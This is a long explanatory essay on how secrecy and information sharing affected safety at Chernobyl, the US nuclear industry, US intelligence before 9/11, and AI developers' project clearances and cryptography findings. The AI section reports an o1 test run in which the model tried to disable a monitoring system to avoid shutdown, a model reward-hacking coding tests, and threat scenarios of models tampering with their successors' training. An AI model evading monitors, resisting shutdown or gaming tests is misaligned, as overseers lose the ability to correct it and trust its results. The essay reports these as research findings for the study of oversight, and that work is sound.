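In their 1992 report, the IAEA's advisers withdrew several accusations against the Chernobyl operators. No rule had forbidden them to run the reactor at low power or with all eight main pumps on, and the chief engineer had authorised them to disconnect the emergency cooling. The advisers still blamed the staff for improvising changes to the test while the reactor was in an unplanned state. They also confirmed that the rod margin had fallen below the limit, but thought the operator probably did not know its value during the critical part of the test.

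Some Soviet specialists had quickly reached the better explanation for the Chernobyl accident. On 1 May 1986, five days after the accident, V. P. Volkov, who led a group studying RBMK safety at the Kurchatov Institute, wrote to the institute's director that the core's design, not the staff's actions, had caused it. A letter carried Volkov's explanation to the country's leaders eight days later. Officials nevertheless blamed staff error at two high-level meetings in June.

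### What secrecy added

The American warnings stalled even though people were free to pass them on. Soviet secrecy also involved a misleading explanation of the Leningrad accident. Operators who heard that a badly made tube had caused it had no reason to suspect a flaw in every reactor of that type. Secrecy also excluded people who might have forced a decision. Until 1984 the Soviet committee that supervised nuclear safety belonged to the ministry responsible for the reactor's design, and no independent body had reviewed that design thoroughly. The IAEA's advisers think such a review would surely have exposed the design's faults.

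The United States also shared its findings sooner than the Soviet Union did. The Kemeny Commission published what it had found about Davis-Besse and the internal memos within seven months of the Three Mile Island accident. Foreign experts waited more than a year for Soviet confirmation of the rod effect, and longer for the earlier history. This delay does not seem to have held up the first repairs. Within about six weeks of the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet authorities had announced changes to the RBMKs, including keeping nearly all the rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core.

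If the Chernobyl staff had known what the 1976 experts knew, they would probably have treated the rod margin as a safety limit and might well have stopped the test. To that extent, the case meets the criterion for blaming secrecy. But the designers already knew about the problem with the rods and left them unchanged for more than two years, and more openness inside the Soviet system might not have changed that. The IAEA's advisers describe poor communication and a weak "safety culture" (the priority that managers and staff gave to safety), and do not blame a specific secrecy order.

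### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The Kemeny Commission recommended that the American nuclear industry set and police its own standards. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit organisation. Its staff review operating events at nuclear plants, pick out those that could happen elsewhere and alert the other utilities, a job nobody had at Babcock & Wilcox. This system should catch near misses such as a stuck valve at a plant running at 9% power.

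INPO also inspects the plants. In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. The commission reported that teams of about 20 people, many on loan from other utilities, spent two weeks at each site every two years. Utilities had to give the teams operating data in advance, let them watch the staff at work and document plans for fixing any problems. INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5, which meant a shutdown.

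INPO kept the grades confidential, but once a year its president took the heads of all 26 utilities into a private room and read out the grade for every site. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. When INPO shared lessons from an inspection more widely, it removed the plant's name. The industry's mutual insurer could see the grades and charged sites with good grades less, which gave utilities a financial reason to listen to INPO even though membership was voluntary.

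The NRC's inspectors at each plant had to read INPO's evaluations but could not take copies or base regulatory action on them, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), an inquiry by GAO, Congress's audit office. The utility still had to report significant safety problems to the NRC, and INPO told the NRC about serious problems at particular plants.

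INPO's officials told GAO that publishing its plant evaluations would make utilities defensive and less candid. Evaluators compared each plant with a standard of excellence stricter than the law required, so even a safe plant's report would list shortcomings. If the public could read that list, a utility might aim only for the legal minimum, which would be easier to defend. The argument is plausible, but it comes from the organisation that benefits, and nobody has tested it by publishing the reports. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold INPO's event reports from a campaign group that had requested them.

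Critics object that this arrangement leaves the public out. GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC had planned a safety notice and dropped it because INPO had already warned the industry. Unlike the NRC's notices, INPO's were not public. One of the dropped notices concerned wrongly adjusted relief valves. The underlying event reports were mostly public, but readers would have had to work out for themselves that other plants might have the same problem. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of INPO's warnings.

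Confidentiality also makes it hard to check whether the regulator acts on INPO's findings. The consumer group Public Citizen compared 56 INPO documents with the NRC's assessments of the same plants. It concluded that the NRC had failed to address issues INPO had raised in all eight areas it evaluated, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*. The Union of Concerned Scientists, another campaign group, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

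INPO's handling of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania offers some support to both sides. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems at the plant, including staff asleep on the job. They kept pressing the company, and INPO's criticism later helped remove several of the company's top executives. But the plant kept running until the NRC ordered it to shut in March 1987, and during that time the people living nearby could not read INPO's warnings.

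American plants have had far fewer emergency shutdowns since the 1980s, and the National Commission gives INPO part of the credit. INPO's share is hard to determine because the NRC also tightened its rules and operators gained experience. But neither INPO nor the NRC stopped a years-long acid leak at Davis-Besse, which had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid by the time workers found the damage in 2002.

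AI companies could not copy this arrangement without changes. For most of INPO's history, utilities sold electricity in separate territories and did not compete for customers, so one utility lost little by admitting a fault to another. They also ran a small number of similar reactor designs, and an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. The National Commission expected the arrangement to be harder to apply in the oil industry, where companies feared exposing their technology to rivals and breaking antitrust law.

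Newer reactor companies have been slower to join INPO. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers. Some said they might join later, and an adviser to one thought it was too early to commit because the NRC had not yet settled its rules for small reactors. Cost and inexperience may explain their hesitation as much as rivalry does. But these companies are developing competing designs with investors' money, and in that respect they are more like AI developers than the utilities that founded INPO were.

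## American intelligence before and after September 11

The nuclear utilities paid INPO to read reports from every plant and warn the others. In 2000 the US government had a similar group for terrorism, the Counterterrorist Center at the CIA, its foreign intelligence agency. The center's staff collected reports from abroad and sent other agencies what they thought each needed. One recipient was the FBI, which investigates terrorism inside the United States.

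On 11 September 2001, nineteen members of al Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's terrorist network, hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. The CIA had known for twenty months that one hijacker, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had an American visa, and for eighteen months that another, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. The FBI learned these facts only in late August 2001.

### The message about the visa

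In late 1999 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, learned that several al Qaeda members were about to travel to Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia. One of them, Khalid al-Mihdhar, arrived there on 5 January 2000. By then the CIA had a photocopy of his passport, which contained a multiple-entry US visa.

A few FBI employees worked in the center's bin Laden unit and could read the CIA's internal messages, or cables. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2004) gives one of them, an agent, the pseudonym Dwight. Dwight opened the cables about the visa within hours and began drafting a report to the FBI that morning. In the afternoon a CIA desk officer added a note asking him to "hold off" for now, on the instructions of the unit's deputy chief, whom the investigators call John. About a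 week later Dwight e-mailed John to ask whether the report was "a no go" or needed rewriting. The investigators found no reply, and the CIA never sent the report.

The investigators' chapter on the case, *Two September 11 Hijackers*, says they could not determine why, because everyone they interviewed claimed not to remember the draft. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005) suggests that the draft was in the wrong format or needed editing. About three hours after adding the note, the same desk officer told several CIA stations that Mihdhar's travel documents had gone to the FBI. No other evidence supports that claim, but anyone who read the message had reason to think the FBI already had the information.

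In March 2000, CIA staff in Bangkok reported that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles on 15 January. Another CIA office replied that it had read this "with interest", but nobody told the FBI or put Hazmi on the watchlist that border officials used. Nobody yet knew that Mihdhar had been on the same flight. The two men settled in San Diego under their own names. Hazmi's number was in the phone book, and for a time they rented a room from an FBI informant.

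Between January and March 2000, some 50 to 60 people read at least one of six cables about the two men's travel, according to the CIA Office of Inspector General. They included managers, analysts, junior staff, and officers on loan from the NSA and the FBI. All four FBI employees then in the bin Laden unit opened a cable or draft that mentioned Mihdhar's visa, though they told investigators that they often only skimmed these documents. The CIA's inspectors blamed excessive workload, unclear responsibilities and a badly managed watchlisting programme. Less than a month before Mihdhar's trip, the center had reminded every field office of its duty to watchlist suspects.

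Secrecy explains part of this. The FBI employees could not pass CIA information to their own agency without the CIA's permission, even by telephone. Without that rule, Dwight would very probably have told the FBI about the visa in January 2000, so this part of the case meets the test for blaming secrecy. But the unit sent out more than 1,000 such reports between July 1999 and the attacks, most of them to the FBI, so it was not refusing to share information in general. There is no sign that anyone tried to report Hazmi's flight and was refused. The FBI also lost track of some of what it received. A CIA officer told two FBI supervisors about the Malaysia meeting, apparently without mentioning the visa, and they recorded the news only in notes, e-mails and briefing papers that their colleagues could not search.

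### The wall

Accounts of the failure often blame "the wall", a set of restrictions that separated intelligence investigations from criminal ones. The wall applied within the Justice Department, which includes the FBI. It caused harm in 2001, but it did not prevent the CIA from telling the FBI about the visa.

The separation between intelligence and criminal investigations began with a 1978 law that set up a special court to approve secret surveillance of foreign powers and their agents. Investigators had to show the court that the target was such an agent, but they did not have to connect the target to a crime as they would for an ordinary warrant. To keep prosecutors from using the court to avoid that requirement, judges allowed surveillance evidence in criminal trials only if the primary purpose of the surveillance had been to collect foreign intelligence. The Justice Department concluded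 that prosecutors must not control intelligence investigations.

Attorney General Janet Reno put the restrictions in writing in July 1995. Prosecutors could advise the FBI on how to keep a prosecution possible but could not direct the surveillance. The rules also required the FBI to notify the Justice Department's Criminal Division when the facts reasonably indicated a significant federal crime. Staff of the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, noted that Reno had meant to increase the flow of information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fingers Point at an Intelligence 'Wall'*.

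The FBI's contact with prosecutors fell sharply instead. The office that took surveillance requests to the court had wanted sole power to decide when the FBI could consult prosecutors. Reno's rules did not grant this, but the office told the FBI to ask its permission anyway. Agents came to believe that they could lose their surveillance over one conversation with a prosecutor, and the FBI's deputy director let them know that breaking the office's rule was a "career stopper". The FBI also began to separate its own criminal and intelligence agents, although Reno's rules covered only contact between the FBI and prosecutors.

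In 2000 the Justice Department told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court about errors in roughly 100 surveillance applications. Many of the applications had described a separation between intelligence and criminal agents that did not exist in practice. The court then required everyone who read the resulting intelligence to sign a statement that criminal investigators could see it only with the court's approval. FBI staff called the statement "a contempt letter" and feared for their jobs. To save the time of checking whether the new rule applied to each report, the NSA put a warning on all its counterterrorism reports that criminal investigators needed permission to see them.

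On 11 June 2001 an FBI analyst brought three photographs taken in Kuala Lumpur to a meeting in New York with agents investigating al Qaeda's bombing of the destroyer USS Cole, which had killed 17 sailors the previous October. The agents wanted to know why someone had been following the men in the pictures. The analyst had found NSA reports that linked Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility, but she withheld them because of the warning. The New York agents already knew of the facility from an earlier case and would have recognised the connection. A CIA analyst in the room knew about the visa and the flight to Los Angeles. Nobody asked him what he knew, and he later said he had no authority to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. Two days later Mihdhar received a new visa, and on 4 July he flew to New York.

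When the FBI began to look for Mihdhar in late August, one of the Cole agents asked to join the search. The same FBI analyst told him that the wall forbade it and that he had to destroy his copy of the request. He wrote back that "someday someone will die". The 9/11 Commission found that the analyst had misunderstood the rules. He could have searched under the existing Cole case, and the NSA had already agreed to let criminal agents see its information. The FBI gave the search to a single intelligence agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead and had 30 days because the analyst had marked the request "Routine".

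Three official reports between July 1999 and July 2001 described how poorly the FBI and prosecutors were communicating. In 2002 an appeals court ruled that neither the 1978 law nor the Constitution had ever required the wall. Staff had made it stricter than the written rules, partly because an agent could lose a career for sharing too much but faced no punishment for sharing too little.

### Phoenix and Minneapolis

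The FBI found two other clues that summer, but nobody connected them with each other or with the search for Mihdhar. In July an agent in Phoenix wrote to headquarters that bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. In August the Minneapolis office investigated Zacarias Moussaoui, who knew little about flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. Immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa.

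The wall complicated the Moussaoui case, because agents who wanted to search his laptop had to choose between a criminal warrant and an intelligence one. But it does not explain why nobody linked Moussaoui to the Phoenix memo. The Phoenix agent had addressed the memo to managers of the headquarters unit that later handled Moussaoui, but they did not see it until after the attacks. The CIA's director, George Tenet, received a briefing on Moussaoui in August titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He considered it the FBI's case and did not raise it with the FBI or the White House.

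### "Need to share"

In its 2004 final report, the 9/11 Commission argued that the government should replace its "need-to-know" culture with a "need-to-share" one. The commissioners objected that it is difficult to judge in advance who needs what, and that need-to-know assumes a leak would do more harm than wider sharing would do good. They thought this last assumption was left over from the Cold War.

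They proposed sharing intelligence more widely while still limiting access. Intelligence reports would separate the information from how it was obtained, so that as many people as possible could read some version. Staff at one agency could search the databases of the others. A reader who wanted more detail could request it, and the network would apply rules to each request and record who had seen what.

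Such a system might well have helped in January 2000. The NSA's database already contained enough information to identify the "Nawaf" in its intercepts as Nawaf al-Hazmi, but its staff waited for other agencies to ask and none did. The State Department had a record that Hazmi, like Mihdhar, held an American visa, issued in the same city and at almost the same time. Someone able to search both databases might have found this before the two men boarded their flight. It is less clear how the system would have helped the 50 to 60 people who had a relevant cable in front of them and did not act.

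### Signals and noise

The best-known explanation for that kind of failure is Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), a study of Japan's surprise attack on the American fleet in Hawaii in December 1941. The Hoover Institution lists several warnings, including news that Japanese diplomats had orders to destroy their codes, and the sight of consulate staff in Honolulu burning papers the day before the attack. But the History News Network recounts that other evidence pointed to attacks on Siberia or the Panama Canal. Wohlstetter calls the clues to the coming event signals and the rest noise. The two look alike before the event, although a signal is "always crystal clear" afterward.

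This case also invites hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was once it is known. Anyone reading about Mihdhar's visa now knows which cable mattered, but the people who received it were reading hundreds of others during an alert over possible attacks at the turn of the millennium. The 9/11 Commission describes those weeks as the one period before the attacks when information about terrorism flowed freely through the government, yet Dwight's report stalled then. More sharing would have increased the amount that already busy people had to read.

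Two pieces of evidence from before the attacks suggest that noise was only part of the problem. First, Dwight saw at once that the FBI should hear about the visa. Second, in the summer of 2001, John, the former deputy chief of the bin Laden unit, was working at the FBI and had become uneasy about the Malaysia meeting. He asked an FBI analyst in his old unit, whom the investigators call Mary, to reread all the material in her free time. On 21 August she found the cable about Hazmi's flight and immediately understood it. The next day immigration officials told her and a colleague that Mihdhar had entered the country in July, and by 24 August both men were on the watchlist.

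In January 2000 Mary had opened one of the cables about the visa and done nothing, because the case belonged to someone else. In May 2001 John had reread the report of Hazmi's flight, but he was worried about an attack in Southeast Asia and did not check whether the men were in the United States. By August the threat reports were more alarming, which must have helped Mary, and she had also been assigned to work out what the old cables meant. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book that the causes of surprise include dangers that "everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of" (quoted in SKMurphy, *thomas schelling on strategic surprise*, 2018).

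Secrecy may also have contributed to the surprise at Pearl Harbor, the case Wohlstetter studied. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages in 1941, but Washington showed the results to very few people to protect the source. The commanders in Hawaii never saw a decoded message in which Tokyo asked its consulate to report which ships lay in which part of the harbour.

The commissioners doubt that watchlisting Mihdhar and Hazmi earlier would have prevented the attacks by itself, since neither man was a pilot and al Qaeda had coped when other recruits failed to get into the country. But they think arresting the two in August 2001 could have derailed the plot.

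Sharing information was not enough to prevent a later attempted attack. On 25 December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a Nigerian, tried to blow up an airliner as it approached Detroit. His father had warned the American embassy in Nigeria about him, and the NSA had intercepted talk in Yemen of an attack involving a Nigerian. Analysts at the National Counterterrorism Center, which the government had set up after September 11 to pool such information, had access to both reports but did not connect them. The White House's review concluded that the agencies had shared the information but failed to put it together. President Obama then ordered them to assign specific responsibility for pursuing leads on the most serious threats.

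### What wider sharing brought

After September 11 the State Department made many of its diplomatic cables available on a classified Defense Department network with hundreds of thousands of users. One user was Chelsea Manning, a 22-year-old Army intelligence analyst in Iraq. In 2010 Manning gave WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, about 250,000 cables and several hundred thousand military reports from Iraq and Afghanistan. The Army found out because Manning confided in an online acquaintance, who reported her.

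More than half of the cables were unclassified, and Robert Gates, then defense secretary, called the consequences for foreign policy "fairly modest", but the American ambassadors to Mexico and Ecuador both lost their posts over cables that criticised officials there. The leak is strong evidence against giving a large workforce access to a whole archive. It is weaker evidence against the 9/11 Commission's proposal, because effective rules on each request would have stopped an analyst in Iraq from downloading cables from embassies all over the world.

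The State Department responded by removing its cables from the network, which also cut off people who had used them properly. The Defense Department disabled copying to discs and memory sticks on most of the network's computers. In October 2011 Obama ordered agencies that handled classified information to set up programmes for detecting insiders who might leak it.

These measures did not stop Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard who maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit. Starting in 2022, he posted classified material, much of it about the war in Ukraine, in chat groups on Discord. The FBI arrested him in April 2023. Wider sharing was only part of the cause, because intelligence units need people to maintain their computers under any sharing policy.

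The Air Force's inspector general found that Teixeira's superiors had caught him looking at intelligence he did not need and told him to stop, but that some deliberately did not tell security officials all they knew. The unit had also been giving its support staff intelligence briefings so that they would see why their work mattered, much as Feynman had done for the soldiers who ran his calculations at Los Alamos. The inspector general thought that the briefings revealed more than that purpose required and made it harder to challenge someone for reading too much. Later in 2023 the Pentagon ordered tighter checks on who needed access, stricter tracking of top-secret documents and better detection of phones in secure rooms.

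### Access for the people who join the pieces

The FBI employees in the bin Laden unit were close to being the readers the government needed, because they were few and could see both agencies' information. But neither agency had defined their duties. Some CIA staff assumed the FBI employees were watching the cables on the FBI's behalf, and one said the CIA was not going to "spoon feed" the FBI. The FBI employees told investigators that searching the cables for the FBI was not their job, and that they would have been less effective if their CIA colleagues had thought they were moles. There was similar confusion about a CIA officer stationed at the FBI's New York office. Agents there believed he was picking out the reports they needed, while he thought they were responsible for coming to look.

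People who have to connect clues from different places need wide access, time to read, a clear duty to look and the authority to pass on what they find. Most other employees need far less. Manning could read embassy cables from countries that had nothing to do with her work, while Dwight could not send the FBI a report about a suspected terrorist with an American visa. The five reviewers in the worked model would need both wide access and the authority to share what they find. Any of them could do great damage by leaking, as the best-informed Los Alamos spies did, but logging what they open, as the 9/11 Commission proposed for its network, would reduce that risk without restricting their access.

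An AI developer could recreate Dwight's problem by appointing a reviewer to read transcripts from every project but requiring each project manager's permission before the reviewer could report their contents.

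## Project clearances at AI developers and the case for secrecy

By 2024 OpenAI was restricting who could discuss some of its projects. At the time it was developing o1, codenamed Strawberry, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The Financial Times described the restrictions, known as information tenting, in July 2025, and several outlets summarised its report. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, employees could open only the projects they were cleared for. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* adds that only people cleared for o1 could talk about it in shared office space.

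One person told the Financial Times that under OpenAI's earlier system, "you either had everything or nothing." That is a poor way to apply need-to-know, because it shuts out safety researchers who lack clearance and lets any cleared engineer leak the whole project. OpenAI later loosened the system so that more people got the parts they needed "without being read in on others", according to the same person, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025).

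The reported complaints about tenting concern slower work and poorer collaboration between teams, and none describes a missed warning sign. OpenAI also let outsiders test o1 before its release, including Apollo Research, a British organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in models. According to the safety report that OpenAI published with o1, the model tried to switch off a monitoring system in 5% of runs when Apollo's test indicated to it that it would be shut down for pursuing its assigned goal. So outsiders saw a worrying sign in a project that many OpenAI employees could not discuss. But Apollo tested the model late in its development and could not see how it had behaved inside OpenAI before then.

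The clampdown sped up after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong rival model. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, training one model to imitate the outputs of another. Clearances can't prevent distillation, because a rival needs only the answers that any customer can get from the public product. OpenAI told the Financial Times that the measures were part of a broader investment in security and were not a response to a particular incident.

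Other developers have disclosed less about their internal rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company limited how many people knew about each of its improvements in training. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some research papers for six months for competitive reasons. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had job candidates leave their phones in a signal-blocking container, according to the Wall Street Journal. Meta gathered its most advanced work in a small group called TBD Lab, and xAI has committed to protecting important model information from theft. Most of these disclosures concern outsiders, and there is much less public information about whether safety staff at these companies may open transcripts from every project.

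### What a thief could take

The most obvious target is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to develop it, and can remove its safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which Nevo, Lahav and colleagues wrote for the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights, from hacking to bribing employees, and defines five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker. Nevo and colleagues thought that no company could yet reach the top level, which requires withstanding a determined operation by a leading state. Google DeepMind later used RAND's levels in its safety framework to specify how well it should protect models with particular dangerous abilities.

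Weights are large, which helps the defender. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. If the company limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, copying the model takes

10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10⁷ bits per second = 800,000 seconds,

or about nine days, during which security staff may notice. Anthropic announced a limit of this kind in May 2025, along with a rule that two people must approve access to the weights.

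RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* advises companies to keep the weights on a few closely monitored systems and to reduce the number of people who can access them. A company can follow this advice without restricting what its staff know about the model. Employees can run the model through a monitored interface and discuss what it does without being able to copy the weights.

Training methods are harder to guard because an employee can memorize an important one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that stealing such methods could be worth as much to a rival as a computing cluster ten or more times larger, and that American companies barely protected them. The best argument for tenting in particular is that limits on downloads can't stop employees from telling others what they remember.

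The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, shows the threat from insiders. In March 2024 the Justice Department announced charges accusing him of moving confidential files to his personal account while secretly affiliated with Chinese AI companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The files mostly described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. Ding's job had given him access to much of this information, so need-to-know restrictions would probably have limited what he took without preventing the theft.

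On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference-room television. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer nine days later, as ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports. According to the criminal complaint, cameras had recorded him about six times in September near the room, which he was not authorized to enter. After finding the device, OpenAI put a camera in the room, and it filmed him checking behind the television. The complaint does not state what he might have wanted to do with any recordings. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

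If the allegations are true, the access rules kept the engineer out of conversations he wanted to hear and made his visits suspicious. The same visits would not have been suspicious in an office where anyone could use any room. The worked model leaves out this benefit of need-to-know because it counts only how many people know a secret, not how easily a company can spot someone trying to learn it.

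Tents also reduce the damage from a single break-in, because an intruder learns less when a company discusses less of its research in one shared forum. In 2023 a hacker got into a forum where OpenAI staff discussed their work, and the company told its employees about the breach but not the public, according to GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn't tell us*.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

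Some findings are dangerous even if no one steals the model that produced them. A method for breaking widely used encryption, for example, would help criminals and spies as soon as they read it.

Developers publish some results of this kind. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system in use.

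On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI disclosing that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics and have always been there. The companies wrote that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public.

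*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the private discussions had been going on since the summer. At least three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing office, that they were making faster progress than expected. They had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government first informed the public on 2 December, when the NSA (2026) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. It urged the operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

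OpenAI also restricted the subject internally. In mid-November, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematics that might break cryptography, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet" and wanted any such work kept need-to-know, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'*.

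Accounts differ on whether the government asked for this. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. The report relied on unnamed sources (Faisal 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also wrote that the Trump administration had asked for a pause, and that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The joint statement doesn't mention a pause, but in it the companies say they have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and begun adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

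The companies are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. Withholding the methods is easy to defend, but without the dates, outsiders cannot check how promptly the companies told the government, or how long the companies and the government then waited before warning everyone else.

The warning was still useful without the methods. A bank can start replacing its encryption without knowing how an attack works, and Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. But the NSA's announcement did not identify the affected systems, so organisations had less help in deciding what to replace first, and rumours spread that AI had broken a major cipher. Two people familiar with the findings told the Financial Times that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, a standard that protects websites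 and online banking.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, supports secrecy about some findings but opposes slowing research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues for careful disclosure because defenders may need time to assess and fix a weakness. It argues against slowing down because cryptography became strong through decades of open attempts to break it, and because nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If American researchers stop looking, their adversaries may find the same weaknesses first. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI, which also have an interest in continuing their research, cite her argument in their joint statement.

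The best reply is that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption, which VandeHei reports some intelligence officials feared. If the companies have not developed an attack, China cannot steal it from them. A pause therefore makes sense if foreign researchers are well behind and the companies' security is weak, while Goldwasser is right if others would soon find the weaknesses anyway. Either way, a pause helps only if organisations use the time to replace their encryption, which they are unlikely to do unless someone warns them.

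No one has disclosed that a model misbehaved in this episode, so it cannot show that secrecy hid an alignment failure. Information did cross two of the barriers. Competing companies found similar problems separately, and the NSA heard from all of them and could compare their findings, much as INPO does for nuclear plants. However, the public could not see how the agency used that position. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than people realise and occasionally slows them, and describes this as "like a secret regulatory regime".

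The restrictions could also make future failures harder to catch. If a model starts attacking a cipher without being asked, someone has to recognise the attack in its transcript. The people who build the new safeguards therefore need to know roughly what the secret findings look like, and they wouldn't if a rule confined all such knowledge to a few cryptographers.

### The case against secret development

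Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, argues in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that companies will by default hide their most important models from the public. AGI here means AI at least as good as the best humans at every kind of mental work. If a company builds it in secret, a small group inside has to judge whether the model is safe. Its members work under the same pressures and may share the same mistaken beliefs, and the far more numerous experts outside cannot correct them. Kokotajlo also objects that secrecy would give the company's leaders enormous power before anyone else knew they had it.

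The worked model has the same weakness when its three teams think alike. Outsiders are valuable partly because they have different habits, as the two non-engineers who investigated Challenger's boosters did.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, examines models that companies use only internally. A company may use its best model for months before releasing it, and AI research is one of the most valuable uses. If that model had goals its developers did not intend, it could tamper with the training or testing of its successors. Each new model might then be harder to check than the last, and users, regulators and independent researchers would have seen none of them. Safety checks done just before release, as many are, would come too late.

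Apollo recommends that developers test for deceptive behaviour before using a model internally, write down who may use it and for what, and set up a body to oversee that use. It also wants companies to give governments selected information about their internal systems, but does not ask them to publish everything. It supports these proposals with examples from other industries, such as work with dangerous pathogens, where safety rules apply long before a product reaches a customer.

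Both papers argue mainly from what could happen, and neither documents a failure that a project clearance hid. A developer could fairly reply that thefts have already happened. But thefts are easier to document, because a company usually finds out that an employee copied its files, whereas a failure that nobody cleared for the project recognised would leave no public record.

A narrower worry is that safety staff may have no clearance for a project, so its own members have to check the model or ask colleagues from each team to do it. NASA's launch reviewers had a similar problem. Safety staff who cannot see a project also cannot tell whether to ask for access. If AI takes over more of the research, a company could run its most important project with only a few people, leaving hardly anyone to notice a problem even if they all had full access.

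Abolishing tents would not automatically fix this. Information spreads poorly in any fast-growing company of a thousand people, and a busy safety researcher may never open the transcripts that a new rule makes available. Access was not enough at the CIA, where FBI employees could open the cables about Mihdhar's visa.

### Guarding weights, methods and warning signs separately

Much of the conflict would disappear if developers could keep weights and training methods secret while sharing warning signs, and some of the critics' proposals assume they can. In a 2024 article for Time, Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball suggested that companies disclose important new capabilities, publish the behaviour they are training for and their arguments that a model is safe, and protect whistleblowers. A company could do all of this without revealing its weights, and probably without revealing its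 best methods.

The invented numbers from the worked model show how much the separation could be worth. Opening a whole project to 1,000 people instead of 20 made sense only if a missed failure did about twelve times as much damage as a leak. Suppose instead that the original 20 keep full access and the other 980 learn only about warning signs. Suppose also that leaking a warning sign does one-fiftieth of the damage of leaking everything. The chance that at least one of the 980 leaks in a given year is about 62%, so the expected extra damage is

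62% ÷ 50 ≈ 1.2% of a full leak per year.

The yearly chance of catching a failure still rises by about 5 percentage points, and the change is now worthwhile if a missed failure does at least a quarter of the damage of a full leak. If people pool their clues only one time in five, the gain shrinks to about 1 point, and the change is worthwhile only if a missed failure does at least slightly more damage than a full leak. Both thresholds assume that a leaked warning sign does one-fiftieth of the damage of a full leak. If it did a fifth, they would be ten times higher.

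Sharing some warning signs seems to carry little risk of exposing trade secrets. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training. It made the tests stop early or skipped them, and its written reasoning included phrases such as "Let's hack". Staff at another company could search their own transcripts for the same behavior, but the description reveals little about how OpenAI built the model.

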